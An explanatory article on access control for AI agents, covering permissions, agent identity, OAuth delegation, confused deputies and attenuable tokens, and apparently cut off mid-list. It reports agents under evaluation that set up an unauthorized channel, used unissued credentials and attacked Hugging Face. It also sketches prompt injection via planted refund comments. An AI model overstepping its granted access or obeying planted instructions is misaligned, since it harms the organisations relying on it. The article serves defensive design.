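# Runtime Access Control for AI Agents: Authentication, Authorization and Zero Standing Privilege

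## What access control does and why agents strain it

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines which actions each person or program may take, such as reading a file, changing a record or sending a payment. Organisations usually set these permissions in advance. An administrator grants them to an account, which keeps them until someone removes them. Runtime access control instead makes the decision when a person or program attempts the action, based on the facts at that moment. Much of the recent work on it concerns AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal.

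Suppose Dana, a regional manager at a retailer, tells an agent, "Find out why North refunds rose in October and clean up the duplicates." The agent will need the refund table. It will probably also look at customer records, since forty refunds to one customer would help explain the rise. It may use the delete function to clean up the duplicates. If it has an email tool, it can ask a store manager about an odd entry, or send the customer file to an address outside the company. Dana didn't mention customers or email, and she didn't say what counts as a duplicate.

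A principal is anyone or anything that can ask for access, so Dana and her agent are both principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described a principal as the "unit of accountability". A permission is one particular form of access, so reading the refund table and deleting from it take two permissions. The agent acts by issuing a tool call, which consists of a tool and its arguments, such as the delete function and the number of the refund to delete. Two components should then handle the call. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a yes or a no, and the enforcement point lets the call through or stops it. A retailer can get every decision right and still lose its refund table if the agent can reach the database without going through the enforcement point.

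### The access matrix and two principles

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, pictured a system's permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, which is a context with certain powers, such as a running program or a logged-in user. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the set of things that domain *i* may do to object *j*. When a program asks to read a file, the file-handling software looks up the cell and refuses if "read" is not in it. A corner of the retailer's matrix might look like this:

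| | Refund table | Customer records | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, delete | read | send |
| Nightly refund report | read | | send |
| Dana's agent | ? | ? | ? |

The last row, for the agent, is the hardest to fill in. Copying Dana's entries into it is easy, but that lets the agent do everything she can, for this task and every other. Lampson worried about a similar problem, so he gave each entry a "copy flag" that determines whether the holder may pass the access on. Without it, nobody could stop a half-debugged subordinate program from giving its access away.

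Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. A capability is an entry from a row, stored as an unforgeable token that the program holds and presents when it requests access. An access control list keeps a column together with its object. For example, the refund table would carry a list of who may read it.

The matrix can hold any permissions, sensible or not. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles, two of which recur throughout later writing about agents. Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since. For Dana's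 agent, complete mediation means that the enforcement point checks the four-hundredth deletion as well as the first. How much access least privilege allows the agent depends on how one reads "the job", because running a region takes far more access than explaining one month's refunds.

Role-based access control grants permissions according to a person's position in the company. The retailer defines a role called "regional manager", lists its permissions (read and delete on the refund table, read on customer records, send on email) and assigns it to Dana. If she moves to finance, an administrator only has to change her role assignment. Roles are coarse, but companies accepted them because reissuing a person's permissions for every task was impractical, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026).

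Attribute-based access control replaces the list with a rule. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a method in which the system compares attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surroundings with a policy. Dana's permission to delete becomes a rule that allows the deletion if the requester's job is regional manager, the refund's region matches the requester's, and the time falls within working hours. Dana's name does not appear in the rule. It applies to her only for North refunds, and stops applying when her job title changes.

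Both methods check one request at a time, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats this as a gap that a manipulated agent can exploit. Reading a confidential document and sending an external message may each be fine, but doing one after the other leaks the document. Dana's row in the matrix permits both. The retailer hardly worries that Dana herself would leak a document this way, because she knows better and would lose her job.

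### People, programs and agents

Access control developed around human users and conventional programs. An agent resembles both in some respects, which is partly why rules made for either fit it badly.

| | A person | Conventional software | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next action | The person, while working | A developer, before release | The model, after each new result |
| How predictable it is | Fairly, through training and habit | Highly: the code lays out the possible paths | Less so: one prompt can lead to different actions |
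| How fast it acts | Slowly enough for a colleague to notice | At machine speed, on a path that someone could test | At machine speed, on a path that may be new |
| Who answers for it | The person, and the employer | The developer and the company that runs it | The user and the company; the agent has nothing to lose |

In conventional distributed systems, the code fixes which component calls which, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An agent chooses that sequence while it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. The same prompt can also yield different outputs because models sample their answers, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They warn that this matters when a model is used as its own guard, because even if it correctly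 refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts on them as if the user had given them. At Dana's retailer, a customer could type such instructions into a refund's comment field. Agents often need to take instructions from what they read, so forbidding this outright would not work well. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool's documentation, which must change an agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool.

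Agents' speed makes these mistakes more damaging. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that an agent can send emails, change code or update records before a person notices that anything is wrong. A clerk who misunderstood "duplicates" might delete a dozen refunds before mentioning it to somebody, whereas an agent could make the same mistake throughout the table in that time.

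In October 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reported Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's argument that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, a term they already use for staff. He argued that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, though he did not claim that the models are malicious. He also argued that the company deploying a model remains responsible despite the provider's assurances. He wants the controls on what a model can reach to sit outside the model. Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire* connects this demand to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms that govern its permissions.

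Companies can give agents identities, limit their privileges and log their actions, as they do with human insiders, but they can't deter agents in the same way. Employees stay within their permissions largely because they understand the purpose of the rules and fear the consequences of breaking them. An agent with the same permissions has no such fear, and it is uncertain how well it understands the rules' purpose.

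### Why permissions set in advance fit badly

Advance permission works reasonably well for phone apps. The developer knows what the app is for, picks suitable permissions from Android's list, and presents them to the user at installation. Anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no such developer or code, only a task in ordinary language. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the task. A follow-up request to summarise the issue calls for a different policy, and by then the agent's context contains text from the page that nobody has vetted. Wiping the context before working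 out the new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Dana's request is harder still, because even after she has typed it nobody knows what the agent will need. Whether it should open customer records depends on what the refund table shows. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a plan that is incomplete when permissions are granted, and add that different plans for the same goal need different permissions. The agent could ask the database for North's refund totals by store, or it could download every region's refunds and sort them itself. Suresh Sridharan of Saviynt, which sells access gateways, told SC Media that an agent sent to fetch one user's sales opportunities might likewise fetch everyone's and filter them afterwards. An administrator who studied only the download plan would see that it needs all of the agent's permissions, but would miss that the task can be done with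 fewer.

Granting broad access is the easy way to keep an agent from stalling. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), developers are tempted to expose a wide range of tools and credentials at the start because an agent's value lies in flexible execution. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that has to summarise the open issues of one code repository needs two read-only tools, and a credential limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack that the paper discusses. But the user's next task is to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Each narrow grant leads to another interruption, so the person who set up the credential soon starts granting broader access.

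*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites two figures from earlier work on how common over-granting is. In one vendor's analysis of cloud services, identities used 1% of the permissions they held. In a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test software automatically, 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. But people over-granted privileges to workflows even though anyone can work out what a script needs by reading it, so they are unlikely to do better with agents, whose needs they can only guess.

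Trimming unused permissions would help less with agents than with scripts, because an agent can also do harm with the permissions it does use. In *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of permission to read email, which an agent can use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. *SkillScope* (2026) bases its definition of excess privilege on this observation. It counts an action as excessive if it falls outside the authority that the user's request conveys, or if the task does not need it, so the same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another.

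Least privilege for an agent must therefore be much finer than a role. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates five levels. At the retailer, someone or something must determine whether the agent sees the email tool at all, whether the current step needs the delete function, which refund the call names, how many of a customer's details a query returns, and how much of this authority a helper agent receives. No administrator will do that by hand for each request. But agents differ from human staff in a way that could help. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a set of permissions when the work is assigned. How well it can do so from a sentence like Dana's is less clear, because the sentence does not define a duplicate.

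### What people can still write down in advance

Shi and colleagues come close to concluding that fixed permissions are useless for agents. They prove that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will ever attempt something outside a fixed set of permissions. The proof rests on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually halt. Suppose a perfect checker of agents existed. Given any program *M* and any input *w*, we could build an agent that is told to simulate *M* on *w* and to carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if *M* halts. Checking this agent would then reveal whether *M* halts on *w*. No program can do that in general, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

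Shi and colleagues' conclusion that static access control is structurally incapable of governing agents does not follow from this theorem. The theorem rules out predicting what an agent will attempt, but an enforcement point in front of the delete function only has to refuse the call when it comes. The agent in the proof would therefore delete nothing, even if it finished simulating *M*.

So the outer limits of an agent's access can be fixed beforehand even though its path cannot. Zhou and Zhang's notation makes the division clear. Let *G* be the permissions available under the current grant, *A*(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*. The agent should look for

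π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

People can write *G* without knowing π. Dana's retailer could decide today that her agent may read refunds only from the North region, may never see card numbers, and may send email only inside the company. *AC4A* (2026) expresses permissions in this form, as a resource together with an action such as read or write. Its designers built the framework because they found that current agents lacked one. If no adequate plan fits inside *G*, the agent can ask for more permissions or offer a reduced result. The retailer could also keep privileged access out of *G* between tasks, which is called zero standing privilege.

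*MetaPermit* (2026) criticises fixed policies written before deployment for making agents less useful when a task requires an action that nobody anticipated. It also criticises letting a language model make authorization decisions at runtime, because the model may produce different policies for tasks that mean nearly the same thing. This second problem is at least as serious, and it is a decent argument for using fixed limits, which apply the same way every time, to prevent the worst outcomes and using runtime judgement only to narrow what those limits allow.

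Access control still leaves room for plenty of harm. An email limit stops the customer file from leaving the company by email, whatever the agent has read in a comment field, but it doesn't prevent overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user authorized while trying to do the user's task. To allow the clean-up Dana asked for, *G* has to include permission to delete refunds in North, and an agent with that permission can delete the wrong ones.

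## Authentication and authorization: why proof of identity does not settle permission

Before Dana's agent can delete a refund, the retailer's system must complete both authentication, which establishes which principal is making the request, and authorization, which determines what that principal may do. South (2025) wrote *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. According to the paper, a service must decide whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. Authentication identifies the agent and the entity, but it does not determine whether the action is allowed.

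In *From ABAC to ZBAC*, Karp, Haury and Davis (2009) distinguish four steps. Identification assigns a responsible party, as when the retailer creates Dana's account. Authentication proves the right to use that identity. Authorization grants a right, for instance by adding Dana to the refund table's access list. The access decision uses all three to accept or refuse a request. These steps can happen years apart, though people often treat them as one. The retailer may have created Dana's account in 2019, granted her the delete permission last spring and checked her password this morning, and it is deciding about refund 4417 now.

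Identity can be right or wrong, and the policy can permit the action or forbid it:

| | The policy permits the action | The policy forbids the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The identity is right** | Dana's agent reads North's October refunds. The request succeeds. | Dana's agent asks for another region's refunds. The request fails. |
| **The identity is wrong** | A thief with the agent's key deletes North refunds. The request succeeds, and the log names Dana's agent. | The thief asks for another region's refunds. The request fails, and the log still names Dana's agent. |

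Authentication exists to prevent cases like the thief's successful deletion, where the policy was applied correctly but to the wrong principal. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a real case. Foreign attackers obtained a commercial signing key, the secret a sign-in service uses to certify its users' identities. They forged tokens with it, got into government email accounts and stole more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

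An action can pass both checks and still be a mistake. Suppose a customer buys two identical jackets and returns both on the same afternoon, so the refund table has two rows with the same customer, date and amount. Dana's agent mistakes the second row for a duplicate and deletes it. Both checks correctly allow the deletion, because the agent really is Dana's, her role includes deletion, and the refund belongs to North, but the retailer's books are now wrong. A stronger password or a key that expired sooner wouldn't have prevented this.

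A prompt injection in a refund's comment field can produce the same pattern, because the request still comes from the real agent, which has permission to make it. Authentication identifies the software that sent a request, but not the source of the instruction behind it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports the same concern from Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, that an agent can show a valid passkey even though nobody has verified its specific intent.

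### How people and programs prove who they are

Dana proves her identity with a mix of something she knows, something she has and something she is. She might type a password and then confirm the login on her phone, or she might use a passkey. With a passkey, the service sends her device a random challenge. She unlocks the device's private key with a fingerprint, the device signs the challenge with that key, and the service checks the signature against the matching public key. The retailer's identity provider then issues a signed token that other applications accept, so she signs in once a day instead of once per application.

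A second factor protects well against a stranger who has guessed Dana's password, but it does little to distinguish Dana from an agent she is helping. Persona (2026), an identity verification vendor, points out that an agent can satisfy all three kinds of factor through legitimate delegation. For example, Dana might approve the login on her phone and then hand the open session to the agent. The login proves that she took part when the session began, but it doesn't identify who is using the session later.

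The nightly refund report has no phone. Developers have usually given such programs an API key, a long secret string that the program sends with each request. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) replaces the stored secret with an identity that the surrounding infrastructure vouches for. SPIRE, the software that implements it, works roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that a program running from a certain software image on the reporting servers is "refund-report".
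2. When the program starts, it asks the SPIRE component on its machine for an identity. It presents no password or key.
3. SPIRE gets facts about the program from the operating system and compares them with the rule.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a signed identity document with a short life, and replaces it before it expires.
5. The program and the database present such documents to each other when they connect, so each can verify the other.

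Cloud platforms offer an equivalent. The platform started the machine, so it can attest to what runs there and supply temporary credentials. Both methods avoid keeping a long-lived secret in a configuration file.

The method depends on controlling the infrastructure. A supplier that can't see into the retailer's servers can't independently verify what SPIRE found there, so South considers SPIFFE a poor fit for agents that work across companies. South also notes that a workload's identity confirms what it is, but an agent's behaviour matters as well. The retailer can't predict that behaviour from the name "Dana's agent".

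### What an agent's identity refers to

An agent can hold a SPIFFE identity like any other program. When it works for a user, South says the system must authenticate both the agent software and the user, and must also capture the user's intent to delegate. But "the agent" could mean several things. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, left a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, wondering why we want to identify agents at all. That question is a good place to start, because identifying each of those things serves a different purpose.

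| What the identity names | What the retailer can do with it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Block a model with a known flaw | Which of the many agents built on that model is calling |
| The software around the model, with its instructions and tools | Restrict or withdraw one product | Which copy of the product is calling |
| The running instance | Trace a deletion to one run, and stop that run | Whose task it was |
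| The person the agent serves | Apply Dana's limits, and ask her about the result | Whether Dana or her agent acted |

For Dana's retailer, the instance and the person matter most, because together they identify which run to stop and whom to ask about it. The model and software version can be included as attributes. South expects companies to start with a similar arrangement, in which a service account's identity token also lists the agent's model, provider and version. For an agent acting directly for a user, South describes an identity derived from the user's session but distinct from it.

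Current practice often falls short of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting models to tools, has relied on a feature that lets any client register itself with a server and receive an identifier. This makes connecting easy, but South warns that it creates many anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation.

Agents also lack some properties that identity systems rely on. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that an agent has no fixed location, may exist for seconds, and can be run a thousand more times by anyone with a copy. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, also warns of "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities change while the trust placed in it stays the same. If the vendor of Dana's agent swaps in a stronger model overnight, the agent keeps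 the same name and credentials but may behave differently. Making the model version part of the identity would expose the swap, but every update would then need a fresh approval.

NIST has not settled how to identify agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

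### What breaks when agents borrow a login or share a key

Many agents have no identity of their own. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's account has much the same effect. A static API key is no better proof of identity, because anyone who holds it can use it.

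The first problem is attribution. If Dana's agent uses her login, the log records that Dana deleted the second jacket refund, and neither she nor the retailer can show whether she or the agent did it. According to South, services usually log an agent's calls exactly as if the user had made them.

Cutting off one agent also becomes difficult. Suppose Dana's agent shares an API key with the nightly refund report and starts deleting legitimate refunds. The administrator can revoke the key, but that also stops the report. If the agent uses Dana's login instead, disabling that login locks out Dana, who probably knows best which refunds were real.

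Long before there were AI agents, Karp and colleagues described how people end up sharing passwords. In their example, Alice wants Bob to monitor one document. She should ask Carol, who owns the site, to create an account for Bob and grant him access. That is a nuisance, so Alice gives Bob her password instead. He gains all of her permissions and never appears in the audit trail. People are tempted to take the same shortcut with agents because setting them up properly takes work.

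Agents can also pass credentials to each other. Kantara's example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations. An investigation by the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had set up an unauthorized communication channel. Around 700 then took part in the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials that nobody had issued to them, shared access information, and exploited vulnerabilities.

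Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, gives an idea of how common borrowed identities are. The report covers an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran in January 2026, with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped to write the questions. Asked how their organisations represent an agent when it acts, respondents could give several answers:

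| How the organisation represents the agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

In the survey, 32% of organisations said they could distinguish agents' actions from those of humans "very clearly". The survey's best-known result, that 68% cannot clearly distinguish them, counts everyone who chose any weaker answer. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity vendor Strata (2026) found that only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The figures for traceability evidently depend a lot on how demanding the question is.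 The figures for shared accounts and human logins are better evidence because they describe access arrangements rather than respondents' confidence, but they too come from a small sample and a sponsor with a product to sell.

Agents plausibly share keys because copying an existing key takes a minute, while building and maintaining authentication for a typical agent can take days. Baron also reports that 23% of respondents put this work at one to three days and 20% at four to ten.

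### Should a request carry an identity or an authority?

The usual remedy is to give every agent its own identity. NIST argues that an agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The retailer's log could then record that Dana's agent made the deletion on her behalf. An administrator could disable the agent without affecting Dana's account, and could deny it permissions that she keeps. When the retailer stops using the agent, it could delete the agent's identity.

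This view has wide support. The Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of filings to another NIST consultation lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those that favour distinct agent identities. Some of them sell identity products, so their support is unsurprising. But government guidance described by Enterprise Security Tech also recommends a distinct identity for every agent, with tightly limited privileges.

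Identifying agents reduces their users' privacy. If every service can recognise Dana's agent, the services can combine their records into a profile of Dana. South suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a single fact, such as that it is authorized to see medical data, without revealing who it is. These methods are still hard to fit into existing identity standards.

Karp and colleagues object more fundamentally to using identity to make access decisions at all. In identity-, role- and attribute-based systems, the requester authenticates to the service, which then looks up what that requester may do. They propose that the request instead carry an explicit authorization for the specific access requested, an approach they call authorization-based access control, or ZBAC.

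The argument for ZBAC rests on the difference between naming a resource and having the right to use it. Suppose a user wants to copy one file over another but gives the two names in the wrong order. An identity-based system correctly identifies the user, sees that they may read and write both files, and carries out the mistaken copy. Under ZBAC, the user attaches only a read permission to the intended source and only a write permission to the intended destination. The mistaken copy fails because the request doesn't include permission to read the intended destination or write to the intended source.

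The same gap allows the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its own authority. In the classic example, Bob runs a service that compiles source code. It takes the names of an input file and an output file, and it keeps a log. Alice names Bob's log as the output file. She has no right to write to the log, but Bob's service does, so it overwrites the log for her. If Alice had to supply write permission along with the file name, her request would fail because she has none for the log. Dana's agent could be tricked in the same way whenever it acts on a comment typed by a customer.

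Karp and colleagues also expect ZBAC to work better between organisations. A service can use an identity only if it knows the person, and roles and attributes need an agreed meaning. They recall that the US National Security Agency spent considerable time getting Defense Department participants to agree on 13 attributes, most of them things like names and email addresses. With ZBAC, Dana would authenticate only to her own company. A supplier would check the authorization the company issued to her and would not need an account for her.

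In the jackets example, if Dana had given her agent authority to delete three particular refunds, ZBAC would have stopped it from deleting a fourth. But she would have had to identify the duplicates herself, which was the tedious part of the job. If she had given it authority to delete any North refund, ZBAC would have allowed the deletion, just as her role did. ZBAC works very well when the requester knows exactly which objects a task involves, but an agent often has to find that out during the task.

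Revocation is another point of dispute. Karp and colleagues argue that ZBAC makes it cleaner because each authorization records who passed it on. If Alice and Dave have both given Bob access to a document, Alice can withdraw her grant without affecting Dave's. South is less optimistic about tokens that holders can pass on without contacting the issuer, because there is no clear mechanism for immediately passing a revocation down the chain.

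Karp and colleagues accept that users must authenticate in their home domain, so that the system knows which authorizations to give them, and that a service may record an identity in its audit log. It is therefore sensible for the enforcement point to base its decision on specific authority and for the log to record who used that authority. In its comments to NIST, the identity vendor SpruceID similarly recommended limiting what an agent can do even after a successful prompt injection, and cryptographically attributing each action to a responsible party.

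### Where the standards stand

South's October 2025 paper concludes that existing standards can handle an agent that uses several tools inside one company while its user is present. They may fall short when the agent crosses between companies, keeps working long after the user has left, or serves several people with different permissions at once. The paper also warns of fragmentation, since Microsoft, Okta and others have released their own agent identity systems, which work together only to a limited extent.

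One draft that South discusses would extend SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many applications. The draft would add a record type for agents, with owners and group memberships. Deleting the record should then remove the agent from every connected system, much as a departing employee's accounts are removed. An OpenID Foundation community group has continued the work and analyzed threats to agents for the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

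NIST's main effort is a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, named SPIFFE, SCIM and several other existing standards as candidates. It concentrated on agents that a company runs itself and left out those from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, has since said that the project will also look at consumer uses, and that more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than starting afresh.

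On October 27, NIST published ten design tenets, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. They call for each agent to have an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which is the distinction that the jacket refunds turn on. NIST acknowledges that today's technology does not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still lists a draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

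Governments face a harder version of the problem because the agents that contact them belong to other people. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar at which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing public infrastructure supports the checks a service should make before it lets an agent act. She rated it "strong" for authenticating the person who approves an action, which a national ID system can do. She rated it "partial" for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and "weak" for proving that someone may represent a company. She listed confirmation that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as "to be built".

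## How an agent receives authority from a person or another agent

Dana's agent has no authority of its own over North's refunds, so it must get that authority from her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to arrange this. In impersonation, the agent receives some of Dana's rights, and the refund service cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the record shows that it is acting for Dana.

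A server can limit impersonation to a few rights, an hour or a single use. But the retailer can't enforce a rule such as "agents may delete at most fifty refunds a day" if every request arrives under Dana's name. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, which also lets the logs distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users choose whether to let an app see their calendar. If the user agrees, an authorization server gives the app an access token, which the app presents to the calendar service instead of the user's password. The token carries scopes, which are labels such as "calendar:read" that each service defines to specify what an app may do.

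In a token exchange, an application trades a token it already holds for one that suits the next service. Suppose Dana has signed in to the agent's application, and the agent now needs the refund service:

1. The agent's software sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Dana, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the refund service and the scopes it wants, here "refunds:read" and "refunds:delete".
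2. The server authenticates the software and validates both tokens. Dana's token may contain a "may_act" field that names the agent as eligible to act for her.
3. The server applies its own policy. It either refuses or returns a new token, together with the token's type, its lifetime in seconds and, if they differ from the request, its scopes.
4. The agent presents the new token to the refund service, which checks it before doing anything.

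| Field in the new token | Dana's case | What the refund service checks |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The retailer's authorization server | It trusts this issuer, and the signature is genuine |
| aud (audience) | The refund service | The token is meant for this service |
| exp (expiry) | 10:05 | The time has not passed |
| sub (subject) | Dana | Dana may do this |
| act (actor) | Dana's agent | The agent may do this for her |
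| scope | refunds:read, refunds:delete | The scopes cover the requested action |

Jones and colleagues leave the token's format and most of the trust arrangements to each deployment, so the right-hand column shows sensible practice more than a fixed list. If the agent sends only Dana's token, the server has no actor to record, so the result can only be impersonation.

The token exchange can give an agent broader or longer access than anyone intended. An agent that asks for "read" and "delete" at both the refund service and the customer service is asking for all four combinations, including the right to delete customers. Revoking the original token also doesn't automatically revoke the new one. If an administrator revokes Dana's token at 10:01, the agent's token works until it expires at 10:05 unless the retailer has built a way to pass the revocation on. Short token lifetimes limit the damage,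 and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts sixty seconds.

Systems also record delegation in different ways. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to show, across different kinds of token, that an agent is acting for a user. Without an agreed format, a supplier that receives a token from Dana's company may not know which field identifies the agent. McGuinness's draft, an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would require every such token to distinguish the registered application, the person who authorized the action and the agent using that authorization.

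### How much authority should the agent get?

The token exchange standard does not prescribe how much authority the server should hand over. A good rule is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the three sets of permissions, the agent's effective rights are

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

Suppose the sets for Dana's request are:

- *U*, what Dana may do: read North refunds, delete North refunds, read North customer records, send email.
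- *A*, what the retailer has approved this agent to do for anyone: read North refunds, delete North refunds, read South refunds, send email.
- *T*, what the task calls for: read North refunds, delete North refunds, read South refunds for comparison, read North customer records.

Only reading and deleting North refunds appear in all three, so *E* contains just those two permissions. The agent can't read South's refunds because Dana can't, even though the comparison would help. It can't read customer records because the retailer hasn't approved this agent for them. And it can't send email, because explaining a rise in refunds doesn't require it.

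If the retailer leaves out *T*, the agent can also send email, since both Dana and the agent are allowed to. An attacker could then plant a comment in a refund record that causes the agent to email the refund table to a stranger, and every check would pass. OAuth scopes can express *T* to some extent, but the agent's software usually chooses which scopes to request. If the model can influence that choice, an attacker who controls the model can request more scopes. *T* therefore has to come from something outside the model, and working it out from a sentence like Dana's is also hard.

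### The confused deputy

Leaving out *U* as well is worse, because the agent then acts with all of its own authority, whoever is asking. This is the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a real case like that of the compiler that overwrote a log for Alice, in which Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, lost its billing records. The compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

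Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the licence and the customer who ran it. The compiler could not specify which to use for a particular write. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who had a right to write there. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and by then the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

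An agent with a broad service account can be misused in the same way as the compiler. Suppose a clerk is allowed to see only her own store's refunds, but the agent she chats with has a service account that can read every region's. If she asks for the South region's refunds, the database returns them because the service account has access. The service account corresponds to the compiler's licence, and South's refunds correspond to the billing file. A delegated token prevents this because it names the clerk, so the database can check her rights as well as the agent's.

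A planted comment is harder to deal with. If it tells Dana's agent to delete a North refund, that deletion is within *E*. Tymshare's programmers could have rewritten the compiler so that each line of code used the right authority. But a language model reads Dana's request and the comment as one text, and nothing reliably makes it use her authority only for her instructions. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose judging an agent system by whether the agent stays within the authority the user delegated, even when an attacker controls the model's entire output. The unwanted deletion meets this standard because it is within that authority, which is a reason to delegate as little as possible.

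### Tokens that can only lose authority

Hardy's remedy, like that of Karp and colleagues, was to make the customer supply the authority to write to a file, in the form of a capability. Some modern capability tokens also support attenuation, which means that a holder can narrow a token before passing it on but cannot widen it. Macaroons, a well-known design, do this with a chain of codes. The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives each token an identifier. It then uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a code that nobody can produce without the key:

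*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, identifier), *s*<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, restriction<sub>i</sub>).

A token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest code. Suppose Dana's agent wants help from a second agent. It adds the restriction "read only", computes the next code using its current one as the key, and gives the second agent the new token. The second agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "read only" because that would require the earlier code, which it never received. The refund service knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check that every restriction holds. Neither agent has to contact the issuer.

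### A permission for each tool call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that issues a capability for each tool call. The agent proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model then checks seven conditions:

1. The system has not quarantined the agent.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source.
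4. The policy allows the tool for the declared intent.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
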